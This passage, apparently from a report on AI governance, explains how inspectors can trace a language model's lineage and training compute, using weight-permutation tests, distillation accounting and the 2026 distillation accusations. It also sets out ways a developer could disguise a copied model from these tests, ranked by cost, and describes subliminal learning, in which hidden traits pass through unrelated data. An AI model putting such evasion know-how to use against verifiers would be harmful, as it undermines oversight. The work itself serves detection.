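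The ministry's explanation also left the boundary unclear. When asked whether teams could use outside encoders at all, the official said that this was common and that the problem was using the weights frozen. That suggests Naver might have passed if it had trained the borrowed encoder a little further, but it would still have failed the core requirement because the weights would not have started from the team's own initialisation. The ministry promised to score teams in later rounds by how much of the training they had done themselves.

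Some critics thought the ministry was asking the wrong question. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told DigitalToday that national independence depends on the right and ability to modify and run a model, regardless of who trained it first. Naver said it could replace the encoder. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University defended the disqualification because the government wanted to use the models in critical infrastructure, but he too asked for more concrete criteria. By June, the ministry had consulted the industry about the criteria for the second round, according to Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*

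Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Upstage passed that round in August. In July it had released a larger model, which it initialised from Solar Open 100B instead of from random weights (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Any claim that the new model is Upstage's own work from the beginning therefore depends on the same logs and checkpoints that Kim presented in January.

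## Models built from earlier checkpoints: Llama descendants and upcycled models

Many developers start a new model from the weights of an earlier one, as Upstage did when it used its first Solar model to start its second. This usually saves compute, and the developer can also change the size of the network, by pruning to make it smaller or upcycling to make it larger. Either way, some of the finished model's weights originated in the earlier checkpoint, and an inspector who has both models' weights can look for them with a lineage test.

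### Pruning

Meta made the two small text models in its Llama 3.2 family, with 1.23 billion and 3.21 billion parameters, from the larger Llama 3.1 8B. According to its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company removed whole parts of that model in a single step and then trained what remained. The two-unit network from the first section, y = 4A + 5B, shows why the training is necessary. For x = 2 it gives 17, but removing unit B lowers the output to 12. Raising A's outgoing weight from 4 to about 5.7 corrects the output for x = 2 but not for most other inputs, so further training has to find the best compromise across inputs.

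Meta combined this training with distillation, in which the pruned models learned to reproduce the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave to each possible next token. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists up to 9 trillion training tokens and 460,000 hours on H100 chips for the 3-billion-parameter model. Calculating these probabilities for both pruned models took another 86,000 hours. The rule C = 6ND gives 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP for the 3-billion-parameter model. But at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, 460,000 chip hours would amount to 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly four times as much. The chips may have run well below that rate, or the hours may include other work. An inspector who had only the chip hours would probably have overestimated the compute.

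Developers can also prune repeatedly. *Ministral 3* (2026) makes each smaller model from the one before it and describes the whole process as a kind of continued pretraining of the first parent. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) gives enough figures to estimate the training compute for most of such a chain. Its developers started with a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, pruned it to 19 billion active parameters and trained the result on 1 trillion tokens. They then pruned it to 10 billion active parameters and again to 4.5 billion, training on 200 billion tokens each time. The last run took about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4% of the 1.3 × 10²³ for the three runs together. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the original model or run the teacher models.

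### Upcycling

Upcycling usually turns a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. In the basic method, as defined in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), the developer copies this block once for each expert and adds a router, which chooses the experts for each token. If the original block outputs 10 and the router gives two identical copies shares of 70% and 30%, they contribute 7 and 3, so the output is still 10. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a version in which the developer first cuts each block into smaller pieces, but the enlarged model still gives the same output as its parent when training begins.

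Experts that start out identical have trouble specialising. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) therefore replaces some of the weights in each copy with random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals. One of its models, with 5.9 billion active parameters, performed about as well as a 13-billion-parameter dense model from the same family while using roughly a quarter of the training compute.

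Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Marco-MoE* to build Marco-Mini from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B-Base. They cut the 3,072 hidden units of each feed-forward block into four slices of 768 and scaled the weights to keep the combined output at the right size. They then expanded the slices into 256 experts, enough for 64 copies of each slice, and randomised part of every copy. The new model had 17.3 billion parameters but used only eight experts per layer for each token, so only 0.86 billion parameters were active at a time. The researchers trained it on another 5.1 trillion tokens.

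The head start from upcycling is temporary. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an experiment with OLMo-1B, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens. A similar model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled version after about 500 billion tokens. From then on, an inspector could not have told from performance alone that one of the models had inherited 2 trillion tokens of training. The developers of the new OLMo model planned a much longer run, so they started from random weights. They also note that an old checkpoint can carry over design choices that make training less stable.

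### Adding up the compute

By the 6ND rule, Marco-Mini's training run used 6 × 0.86 × 10⁹ × 5.1 × 10¹², or 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. If Alibaba trained the parent on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the larger Qwen3 models, the parent used another 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, which is the figure Jiang and colleagues list as Marco-Mini's training compute, so they apparently counted the parent. They don't explain the calculation, and the same method doesn't give their figure for a smaller sister model.

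The comparison also includes Llama 3.2 3B, at 1.62 × 10²³ FLOP. This figure follows from the model's 3 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, and excludes the compute used to train its parent. *UberWeb* lists 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 15 trillion tokens, apparently Llama 3.1 8B.

| Compute in FLOP | Marco-Mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Run compute | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²³ |
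| Parent's training | 1.3 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Both together | 1.56 × 10²³ | 8.8 × 10²³ |
| Figure listed by Jiang and colleagues | 1.56 × 10²³ | 1.62 × 10²³ |

Counted consistently, the Llama model took about six times as much compute as the other model, whether or not the parents are included, although the published figures are nearly equal. The sums in the third row are still less than the full lineage compute, because they leave out teachers and generated text. Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, to rewrite and translate training text for Marco-Mini. If Alibaba trained that model on 36 trillion tokens too, it took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about four times Marco-Mini's sum.

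Other researchers count only the compute of the latest run. *DivMoE* (2026) lists the same 26,500 chip hours for a model trained from scratch and for an upcycled one, because both trained on 500 billion tokens after the starting point. This is reasonable for comparing methods when the checkpoint already exists, but it is a very poor guide to lineage compute. In *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026), the longest runs covered about 209 billion tokens after upcycling from small Qwen3 models. On the same assumption about Qwen3's training, those runs took about 1% as much compute as training the parents.

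### The permutation test

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests for whether a pair of models share inherited weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models' weights are independent. This holds if their developers drew the random starting weights separately, even if both models were trained on the same text or one was trained on the other's answers.

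To reject the null hypothesis, a researcher has to know how similar two unrelated models could be by chance. Training a 7-billion-parameter model a hundred times would be far too expensive, but the researcher can shuffle its hidden units instead, which takes almost no compute. The starting weights of all the units in a block come from the same random distribution, so the units are equally likely to start in any order. Common optimisers also treat all the units alike, so if the units had started in another order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore just as likely a result of training as the real one.

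Suppose a researcher makes 99 shuffled copies of the real model and ranks all 100 versions by how closely their weights match a second model's. If the two models are independent, the real version is no more likely to match best than any shuffled copy, so it has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. This probability is the p-value. It follows from the symmetry between the units and requires no assumption about how the second model was trained. A developer can therefore test a suspected copy without trusting its maker's account.

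With 99 copies the p-value can't fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version. It pairs up the two models' hidden units by similarity and checks whether the partners are in the same order, as they should be in a fine-tuned copy. In an unrelated model, their order is random. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the two orders are:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If the partners of five units are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, then r is 0.9. If they are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, then r is −0.3. Five units are too few to prove much, but each feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336. With that many, chance would produce a correlation of 0.05 or more about once in a billion tries. The blocks can be shuffled separately, so each provides independent evidence. A standard formula combines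 their p-values into one.

### Results on known families

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The faster version of the test gave every related pair a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, close to the smallest number that ordinary software can store at full precision. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts.

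The models' outputs were much less informative. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on computer code, yet CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, an unrelated model. CodeLlama's weights still showed the relationship clearly, as did those of Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama. Llemma had trained on 750 billion tokens since Llama 2, which is 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. This is good evidence that ordinary further training doesn't erase the order of the units, at least up to that number of tokens.

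The test also linked Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, showed no sign of a relationship to Llama 2 70B, with p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data with different starting weights and data orders. The lowest p-value from the faster version of the test was 0.12 across four checkpoints of up to 18 billion tokens, so using the same recipe did not make the models look related.

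### Models with reordered units or a different shape

Reordering a copied model's hidden units can defeat the permutation test, which also requires two models of the same shape. Zhu and colleagues' second test avoids both problems by aligning the hidden units first.

In most current language models, each hidden unit of a feed-forward block has two lists of incoming weights, called the gate and the up-projection, and the block multiplies their results. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both lists together, or the model's output changes. The second test pairs the two models' units by gate activity, then again by up-projection activity, and checks whether the pairings agree. If a reordered copy has moved unit 1 to position 3, both pairings should match unit 1 with unit 3. For unrelated models, the pairings should agree no better than random shuffles.

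This isn't proven for unrelated models, because training adjusts both of a unit's lists together. The second test's score therefore behaves like a p-value but isn't an exact one. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. All 69 related pairs scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. This supports treating scores in the ordinary range as probabilities, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm that a score of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ means a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

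The alignment can also show which parts of a model a developer reused. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.2 3B has 28, which makes 896 possible pairs. Zhu and colleagues accepted a match only if its score was below 0.0001, so they could expect about 0.09 false matches in total. They identified which of the larger model's layers the smaller one's layers came from. In the first layer, the 8,192 units that Meta kept were spread across the original 14,336. Meta had announced that it pruned the model, but these details came from analyzing the weights.

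Matching can also detect partial reuse. StripedHyena-Nous-7B contains some layers from Mistral-7B. In the first layer, one set of attention weights matched with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, while the gate and up-projection weights showed no significant match (p-values of 0.52 and 0.72). Zhu and colleagues tested no upcycled models. The method seems likely to work on them because much of each expert starts as a copy, but randomising some of the weights and training on trillions more tokens would make the comparison harder.

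To try the second test on more drastic changes, the researchers modified Vicuna-7B v1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They replaced one of its 32 feed-forward blocks with a new block of twice the width and random weights, then trained the new block to imitate the old one's output. They repeated this for each block separately. The score against the corresponding Llama 2 block was below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for 31 of the new blocks and about 10⁻²⁶ for the other, which imitated its original poorly.

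The new blocks contained no copied weights, so the second test apparently detects close imitation of a block as well as inheritance. That makes the test harder to evade, but it also means that a low score doesn't always prove that someone copied weights. Each experiment left the other 31 blocks unchanged, and the new block could learn directly from the old one's internal output. A new model trained only on another model's written answers can't learn from those internal outputs, and the experiments don't show whether the test would detect such a model.

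Both tests need the weights of a suspected ancestor. In the Solar dispute, an inspector could have tested Solar against GLM-4.5-Air because both were public, but a negative result would have ruled out only that ancestor. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) looks for a looser relationship between models of the same series, which share a training process but may differ in size and needn't share any weights. Whether a match is evidence of copying therefore depends on what kind of relationship the test detects.

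### Which model came first

A lineage test that measures similarity can show that two models are related, but not which was built from the other or whether both descend from a third. If two developers accuse each other of copying, release dates often settle who is right, but a developer may have kept the older model private.

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) tried to recover whole family trees of models from their weights. They found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their ancestry. In a test tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights correlated at 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps between them. Their program therefore connects the models with the closest weights.

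The program finds the direction of each connection using kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers. The lists (−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1) and (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) have the same average and spread, but the first has a kurtosis of 1 and the second has a kurtosis of 4. Horwitz and colleagues found that the kurtosis of a model's weights tends to rise during broad pretraining and fall during specialised fine-tuning. The model with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent if the two are connected by fine-tuning, and the child if they are connected by further pretraining. The user has to tell the program which kind of training took place, and the parties to a dispute may disagree about this. The method also assumes that all the models in a tree have the same architecture, so it doesn't cover pruning or upcycling.

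In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a third model from the same family to work out which of two models came from the other. In an example with only two weights, the parent is at (0, 0), and developers fine-tune it separately into child A at (3, 0) and child B at (0, 4). Seen from the parent, the two children lie in perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0. Seen from A, the parent and B lie in more similar directions, with a cosine of 0.6, because the path to B leads partly back towards the parent. An inspector who has the parent and A, and knows only that one came from the other, can use B as the third model and choose the one with the lower cosine as the parent.

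This rule fails if the two children changed in directions that are too similar. It works only when the cosine between their changes is less than half the ratio of the length of A's change to the length of B's. If A changed only a tenth as much as B, even a cosine of 0.06 would give the wrong answer. Such cases seem uncommon in practice. Across 176 models from 16 families, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of decisions with a single third model. A variant found the original base model in all 16 families. The correct answers came from the models' descriptions on Hugging Face, so any mistakes there would affect these figures.

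The method works only if the inspector already knows that the models belong to one family. When only the models' outputs are available, a test by Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena can often establish this by comparing next-token predictions. In a trial reported in *Witness Overlap*, the test found about 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly linked about one in 2,400 unrelated pairs. But it doesn't show which model is the parent, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out.

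### From ancestry to compute

Linking a model to a known ancestor can raise the lower bound on the total compute used across its lineage. Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, and Llemma's 750 billion further tokens added about 3.2 × 10²². An inspector who knew only about the later training would miss nearly three quarters of the total. The inspector also needs to know which model descends from the other, because Llama 2's training counts toward Llemma's total only if Llemma is the descendant.

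The p-value alone doesn't justify adding the ancestor's full compute, because it would also be tiny if the developer had branched off from an early checkpoint, before most of the ancestor's training. If two developers trained separately from the same file of random weights, their models would have no training in common but still would not be independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. An inspector therefore needs dated checkpoints or other evidence of where the models diverged.

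Lineage tests can also miss most of the compute behind a model. They link Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights it inherited, but their null hypothesis doesn't cover what it learned from its 70-billion-parameter teacher. If Meta also trained that teacher on 15 trillion tokens, the teacher's training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times as much as the 3B model and its 8B parent combined.

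## Distilled models: where the compute went and what copying costs

A lineage test can't match a distilled student model to its teacher if the student started from its own random weights. The teacher's training still counts toward the student's lineage compute, and can be by far the largest part of it.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

In ordinary pretraining, the correct answer at each position is the token that actually came next. If that was "mat", the loss is −ln Q(mat), where Q(mat) is the probability that the model gave to "mat". Distillation from output probabilities replaces the single correct answer with the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "mat" 80% and "rug" 20%, the student's loss is

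−0.8 × ln Q(mat) − 0.2 × ln Q(rug)

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the student also gives the two words 80% and 20%. If the student gives them 60% and 40%, the loss is 0.59, and the difference of 0.09 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. From one sentence, the student learns that "rug" would have been a reasonable guess too. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities at every position, and usually the same tokenizer for both models, so this method mostly suits companies that distil their own models, as Meta did for its small Llama 3.2 models.

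Distillation from generated text requires only the teacher's answers, so anyone who can buy access to a model can do it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the developer sends the teacher a list of queries, saves the responses, and trains the student to predict them token by token with the ordinary loss.

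### The compute in each stage

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the compute behind a distilled model into three parts. If the teacher has N parameters and trained on D tokens, and the student has n parameters and trains on d tokens, the total is approximately

C = 6ND + 2Nd + 6nd

The first term is the compute used to train the teacher, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's tokens, and the third is the compute used to train the student. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained six teachers on about 20 tokens per parameter each. The largest had 7.75 billion parameters, which implies about 155 billion tokens. The table pairs this teacher with a student of 1.82 billion parameters trained on 36.4 billion tokens, a size and training length also used in their experiments. The last column is a hypothetical example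 at the scale of current models, in which a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, generates one trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters.

| Stage | Apple's models (FLOP) | Hypothetical example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 7.2 × 10²¹ (88%) | 10²⁶ (99%) |
| Running the teacher | 5.6 × 10²⁰ (7%) | 8 × 10²³ (0.8%) |
| Training the student | 4.0 × 10²⁰ (5%) | 1.8 × 10²³ (0.2%) |

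The figures for Apple's models are rough, because the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter is less accurate for such small networks. Busbridge and colleagues don't count the teacher's training when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. That makes sense for a developer planning a budget, but in the example it leaves out 99% of the lineage compute.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text can take far less compute than this. In one experiment in *Watermark Basins* (2026), researchers collected 5,000 worked solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B on those that passed a quality filter. The student's scores on two mathematics tests rose substantially. If the solutions averaged 5,000 tokens, the teacher used 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write them, and one pass of training on all of them would take 4.5 × 10¹⁷. A single H100 could do both in under an hour at 4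 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Nearly all the compute had already gone into pretraining the student and creating the teacher, which DeepSeek had itself distilled from its larger model R1.

Busbridge and colleagues also calculated how to divide a fixed compute budget to get the best student. For a student with less than about 3 billion parameters, most of a 10²¹ FLOP budget should go to training the teacher. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer should use about equal amounts for training the student and running the teacher, and much less for training the teacher. For a student with more than about 10 billion parameters, a 10²⁵ FLOP budget should be split roughly equally among the three stages. Even an inspector who knew a student's training compute therefore couldn't multiply it by a standard factor to get the total.

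### What an inspector could learn from the student

Suppose an inspector has only the file of the 30-billion-parameter student, and estimates that matching its test scores from scratch would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the best known methods. That is enough to train a model of this size on ten trillion tokens. The estimate is a correct lower bound on the lineage compute, though the true figure is 56 times as high. It would be ten times too high as an estimate of the run compute.

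The experiments at Apple support using such a bound for distilled models. When the researchers counted the teacher's training, the best student for a given total compute always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained directly on text. If that holds generally, nobody can get below the bound by training a teacher first. However, the largest models had 12.6 billion parameters, and the comparison uses loss on English web text, not test scores.

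The student's loss reveals much less about the teacher. In these experiments, the teacher's size and training tokens affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a larger one trained on less, despite using a very different amount of compute, and their students would be equally good. Beyond a certain point, stronger teachers also produced worse students, because the students could no longer imitate them well. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it means that a mediocre student may have had a mediocre teacher or an excellent one.

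How much of its teacher's ability a student loses depends on the student's size and the number of tokens it trains on. A small student falls short of its teacher's loss, but a large enough one with enough tokens approaches it, and in some runs the student outperformed its teacher. The scaling law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. According to this law, distillation beats direct training only up to a certain number of tokens, which rises with the student's size. But it is hard to tell from a gap in loss how much ability the student lost, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss and very different test scores.

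### Whether a new model hides its past

Distillation seems well suited to hiding where a model came from. The student starts from random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. The teacher could be a rival's model that the developer queried over the internet, an open model on the developer's own chips, or a secret model that a state trained in breach of an agreement. If these teachers wrote similar text, their students would be similar too. An inspector who finds no inherited weights would therefore seem to have learned almost nothing about the model's past.

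People who reject this conclusion accept that such histories are possible. They argue that copying takes compute, queries and time, that the copy loses some quality, and that the work leaves evidence outside the student. In the hypothetical example, at $2 an hour for an H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, writing the trillion tokens costs about $1.1 million and training the student costs $250,000. Chips often run well below that rate when they write text, so the real bill could be several times higher. Training the teacher would have cost about $140 million.

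A developer without its own teacher model has to collect answers from someone else's model. A trillion tokens is 500 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. The largest campaign in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which the company attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even at that pace, collecting 500 million answers would take five and a half months, and all of them would pass through the provider's servers. A developer that wants only particular skills needs far fewer answers, as the 5,000 mathematics solutions show.

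A full-size copy takes much more compute. At 6 FLOP per parameter and token, the teacher's 10²⁶ FLOP correspond to about 42 trillion training tokens. If the student had the same size and trained on as much text, generating that text with the teacher would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training the student on it would take another 10²⁶. In total, the copy would take a third more compute than the original.

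The student might need less text than that, but an exact copy still requires some minimum amount of compute. At 16 bits per weight, 400 billion weights contain 6.4 × 10¹² bits. If each token reveals about one bit, the teacher has to generate at least 6.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Building a model with only similar abilities doesn't require all those bits.

The next table ranks broad classes of disguise by the compute they require, as a share of the original 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure for further training is based on an assumed 750 billion tokens, the amount of training between Llama 2 and Llemma, and the figure for restructuring is based on an assumed 5 trillion.

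| Class of disguise | Compute | Loss of ability | Where evidence may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the weights | Almost none | None | Weights, after alignment |
| Distilling into a much smaller new model | 1% | Probably large | Style of writing, the teacher and its access logs |
| Training the copy further | 2% | Little or none | Weights |
| Restructuring the copy and retraining it | 12% | Little or none | Some of the weights |
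| Distilling into a new model of the same size | Up to 133% | Probably small | Style of writing, the teacher and its access logs |

Lineage tests have a good chance of working on the classes that keep the old weights, as the Llama descendants showed. Only distillation removes those weights completely, and the developer then has to choose between a less capable copy that takes little compute and a good copy that takes about as much compute as the original.

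Cost deters a developer only if it exceeds the benefit of concealment. As a rough rule, a disguise pays if

cost of the disguise < reduction in the chance of discovery × penalty

The cost of a disguise includes the value of any ability the model loses. Suppose discovery would cost a developer $100 million, and a disguise lowers the chance of discovery from 80% to 30%. The disguise is then worth up to $50 million. A small student model costs far less than that, at a few million dollars, so it is worth making unless the developer gives up a much more valuable model by using it. A full-size copy costs about $185 million, which is more than the disguise is worth.

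A state that has secretly trained the teacher needs only about 1% more compute to make the small student, so the extra compute won't deter it. But it still has to hide the original training, which would have occupied tens of thousands of chips for months. Distilling the model afterwards doesn't remove the evidence of that training.

A company that copies a rival's model to get its abilities also gets weights with no inherited traces, and this disguise adds no expense. In the example, writing the text and training the student take 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of the 1.8 × 10²⁴ needed to train an equally good model directly. That saving is modest, and high prices from the rival could cancel it, but the company may save much more in research and time. The argument from cost is therefore convincing for full-size copies and fairly weak for small ones, where detection depends on evidence from the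 student's text or from outside the model.

### Traces of the teacher

A student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from text that appears unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises this effect, which Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the training data never mentioned them. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in small models from Alibaba and Google.

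An inspector might be able to use this hidden trace, but only when the teacher and student share starting weights. Cloud and colleagues generally saw no effect when the two came from different base models. This is because the change that gives the teacher a preference for cats also slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can best reproduce those numbers by changing its own weights in a similar way, so it also picks up some of the preference. In a network that started from other random weights, learning the same numbers changes the weights in an unrelated direction.

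A student trained from new random weights should therefore show no subliminal traits. When the effect does occur, the two models share ancestry, which a lineage test could find more directly. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. If so, the effect may not appear when the developer trains all the weights, even between closely related models.

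Ordinary writing habits are a better clue to a student model's teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a known list of candidates, using tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence, but students did copy their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as an article followed by two adjectives and a noun. A student can apply such a pattern to any subject, which may be why it carries over better than particular words.

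Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found it very difficult to identify a teacher from the student alone, but much easier with an earlier version of the student for comparison. They measure how well each version predicts text from every candidate teacher. Suppose the student's loss is 0.9 on teacher A's text and 0.8 on teacher B's. The lower loss on B's text may just mean that it is easier to predict. If the earlier version's losses were 1.5 and 0.9, the student has improved by 0.6 on A's text and by only 0.1 on B's, so A is the more likely teacher.

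To test the method, they fine-tuned four small models on text from three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher for every student from a list of four candidates, one of which had taught none of them. In the clearest cases, the right teacher ranked first on all of about 200 test texts. Comparing the raw losses, without the earlier version, gave the wrong teacher for all 12 students of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers also applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose training history isn't fully public, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best match.

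These results cover the simplest case, in which one teacher supplied the text for the last stage of training. The inspector needs the student's probabilities for each token and a version of the student from before it learned from the teacher. If the student trained on the teacher's text from the beginning, only its developer might have such a version. The true teacher also has to be among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues can sometimes conclude that no candidate fits, but an inspector can't include a secret model. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences of a distilled model to the teacher or the original student by comparing the probabilities those two models give each sentence, so it also requires both models.

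Current AI models can also guess which company's model wrote a text, without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave them stories and articles from 34 models by 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight companies. The guessers usually mistook Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for OpenAI's GPT.

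Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation might explain these mistakes. It's a reasonable guess for Kimi K3, since US agencies accuse Moonshot of training it on Claude's answers. The result for Qwen3.8 fits less well with Anthropic's claim that Alibaba distilled Claude into the three preceding versions of Qwen. Alibaba may have used several teachers, or changed them between versions. A model that doesn't recognise a style may also just name a famous company. And a lot of text by Claude and GPT is now on the internet, so a model could pick up their habits even if its developer never queried them.

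A provider can make its text easier to trace by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice. In the mathematics experiment described above, students trained on watermarked solutions scored about as well as one trained on ordinary solutions, so the watermark didn't make the text less useful to a copier. Rawat and colleagues note that further training can often weaken or remove such marks. A watermark also helps only if the teacher's owner wants others to find the copies, and a state hiding its own teacher wouldn't want that.

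### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave the number of exchanges for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
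|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

Exchanges vary in length, so these counts don't directly give the teacher's compute. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion, or nearly a third of the text in the hypothetical example. But not every exchange produced training text. Anthropic says that Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed Claude's answers to their own customers.

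Anthropic's evidence came mainly from its own records. In February, it listed internet addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, with some corroboration from other companies. It said it had used the metadata to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek and had matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of this required examining the student models, and Anthropic had detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

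Access logs can show who asked for what, but usually not what the customer did with the answers. The September cases are unusual because some developers also used Claude for the training work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so the exchanges contained information about the training. SenseTime also bought transcripts from resellers that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Those conversations would look to a provider like ordinary use by many separate customers, so a count based on suspicious accounts could easily miss them.

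Outsiders can't check the logs, and the companies that hold them compete with the developers they accuse. Lawfare reports that Anthropic earlier told US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The later count of 151 million covers a longer and partly different period, and outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from new traffic and how much from attributing more accounts to Alibaba. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the detailed account of several separate campaigns makes it likely that large-scale copying took place.

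Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a September joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, which is a fair objection if readers take the figure for the cost of the whole lineage. They are less careful when they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 that January, so they can't have contributed to the original R1.

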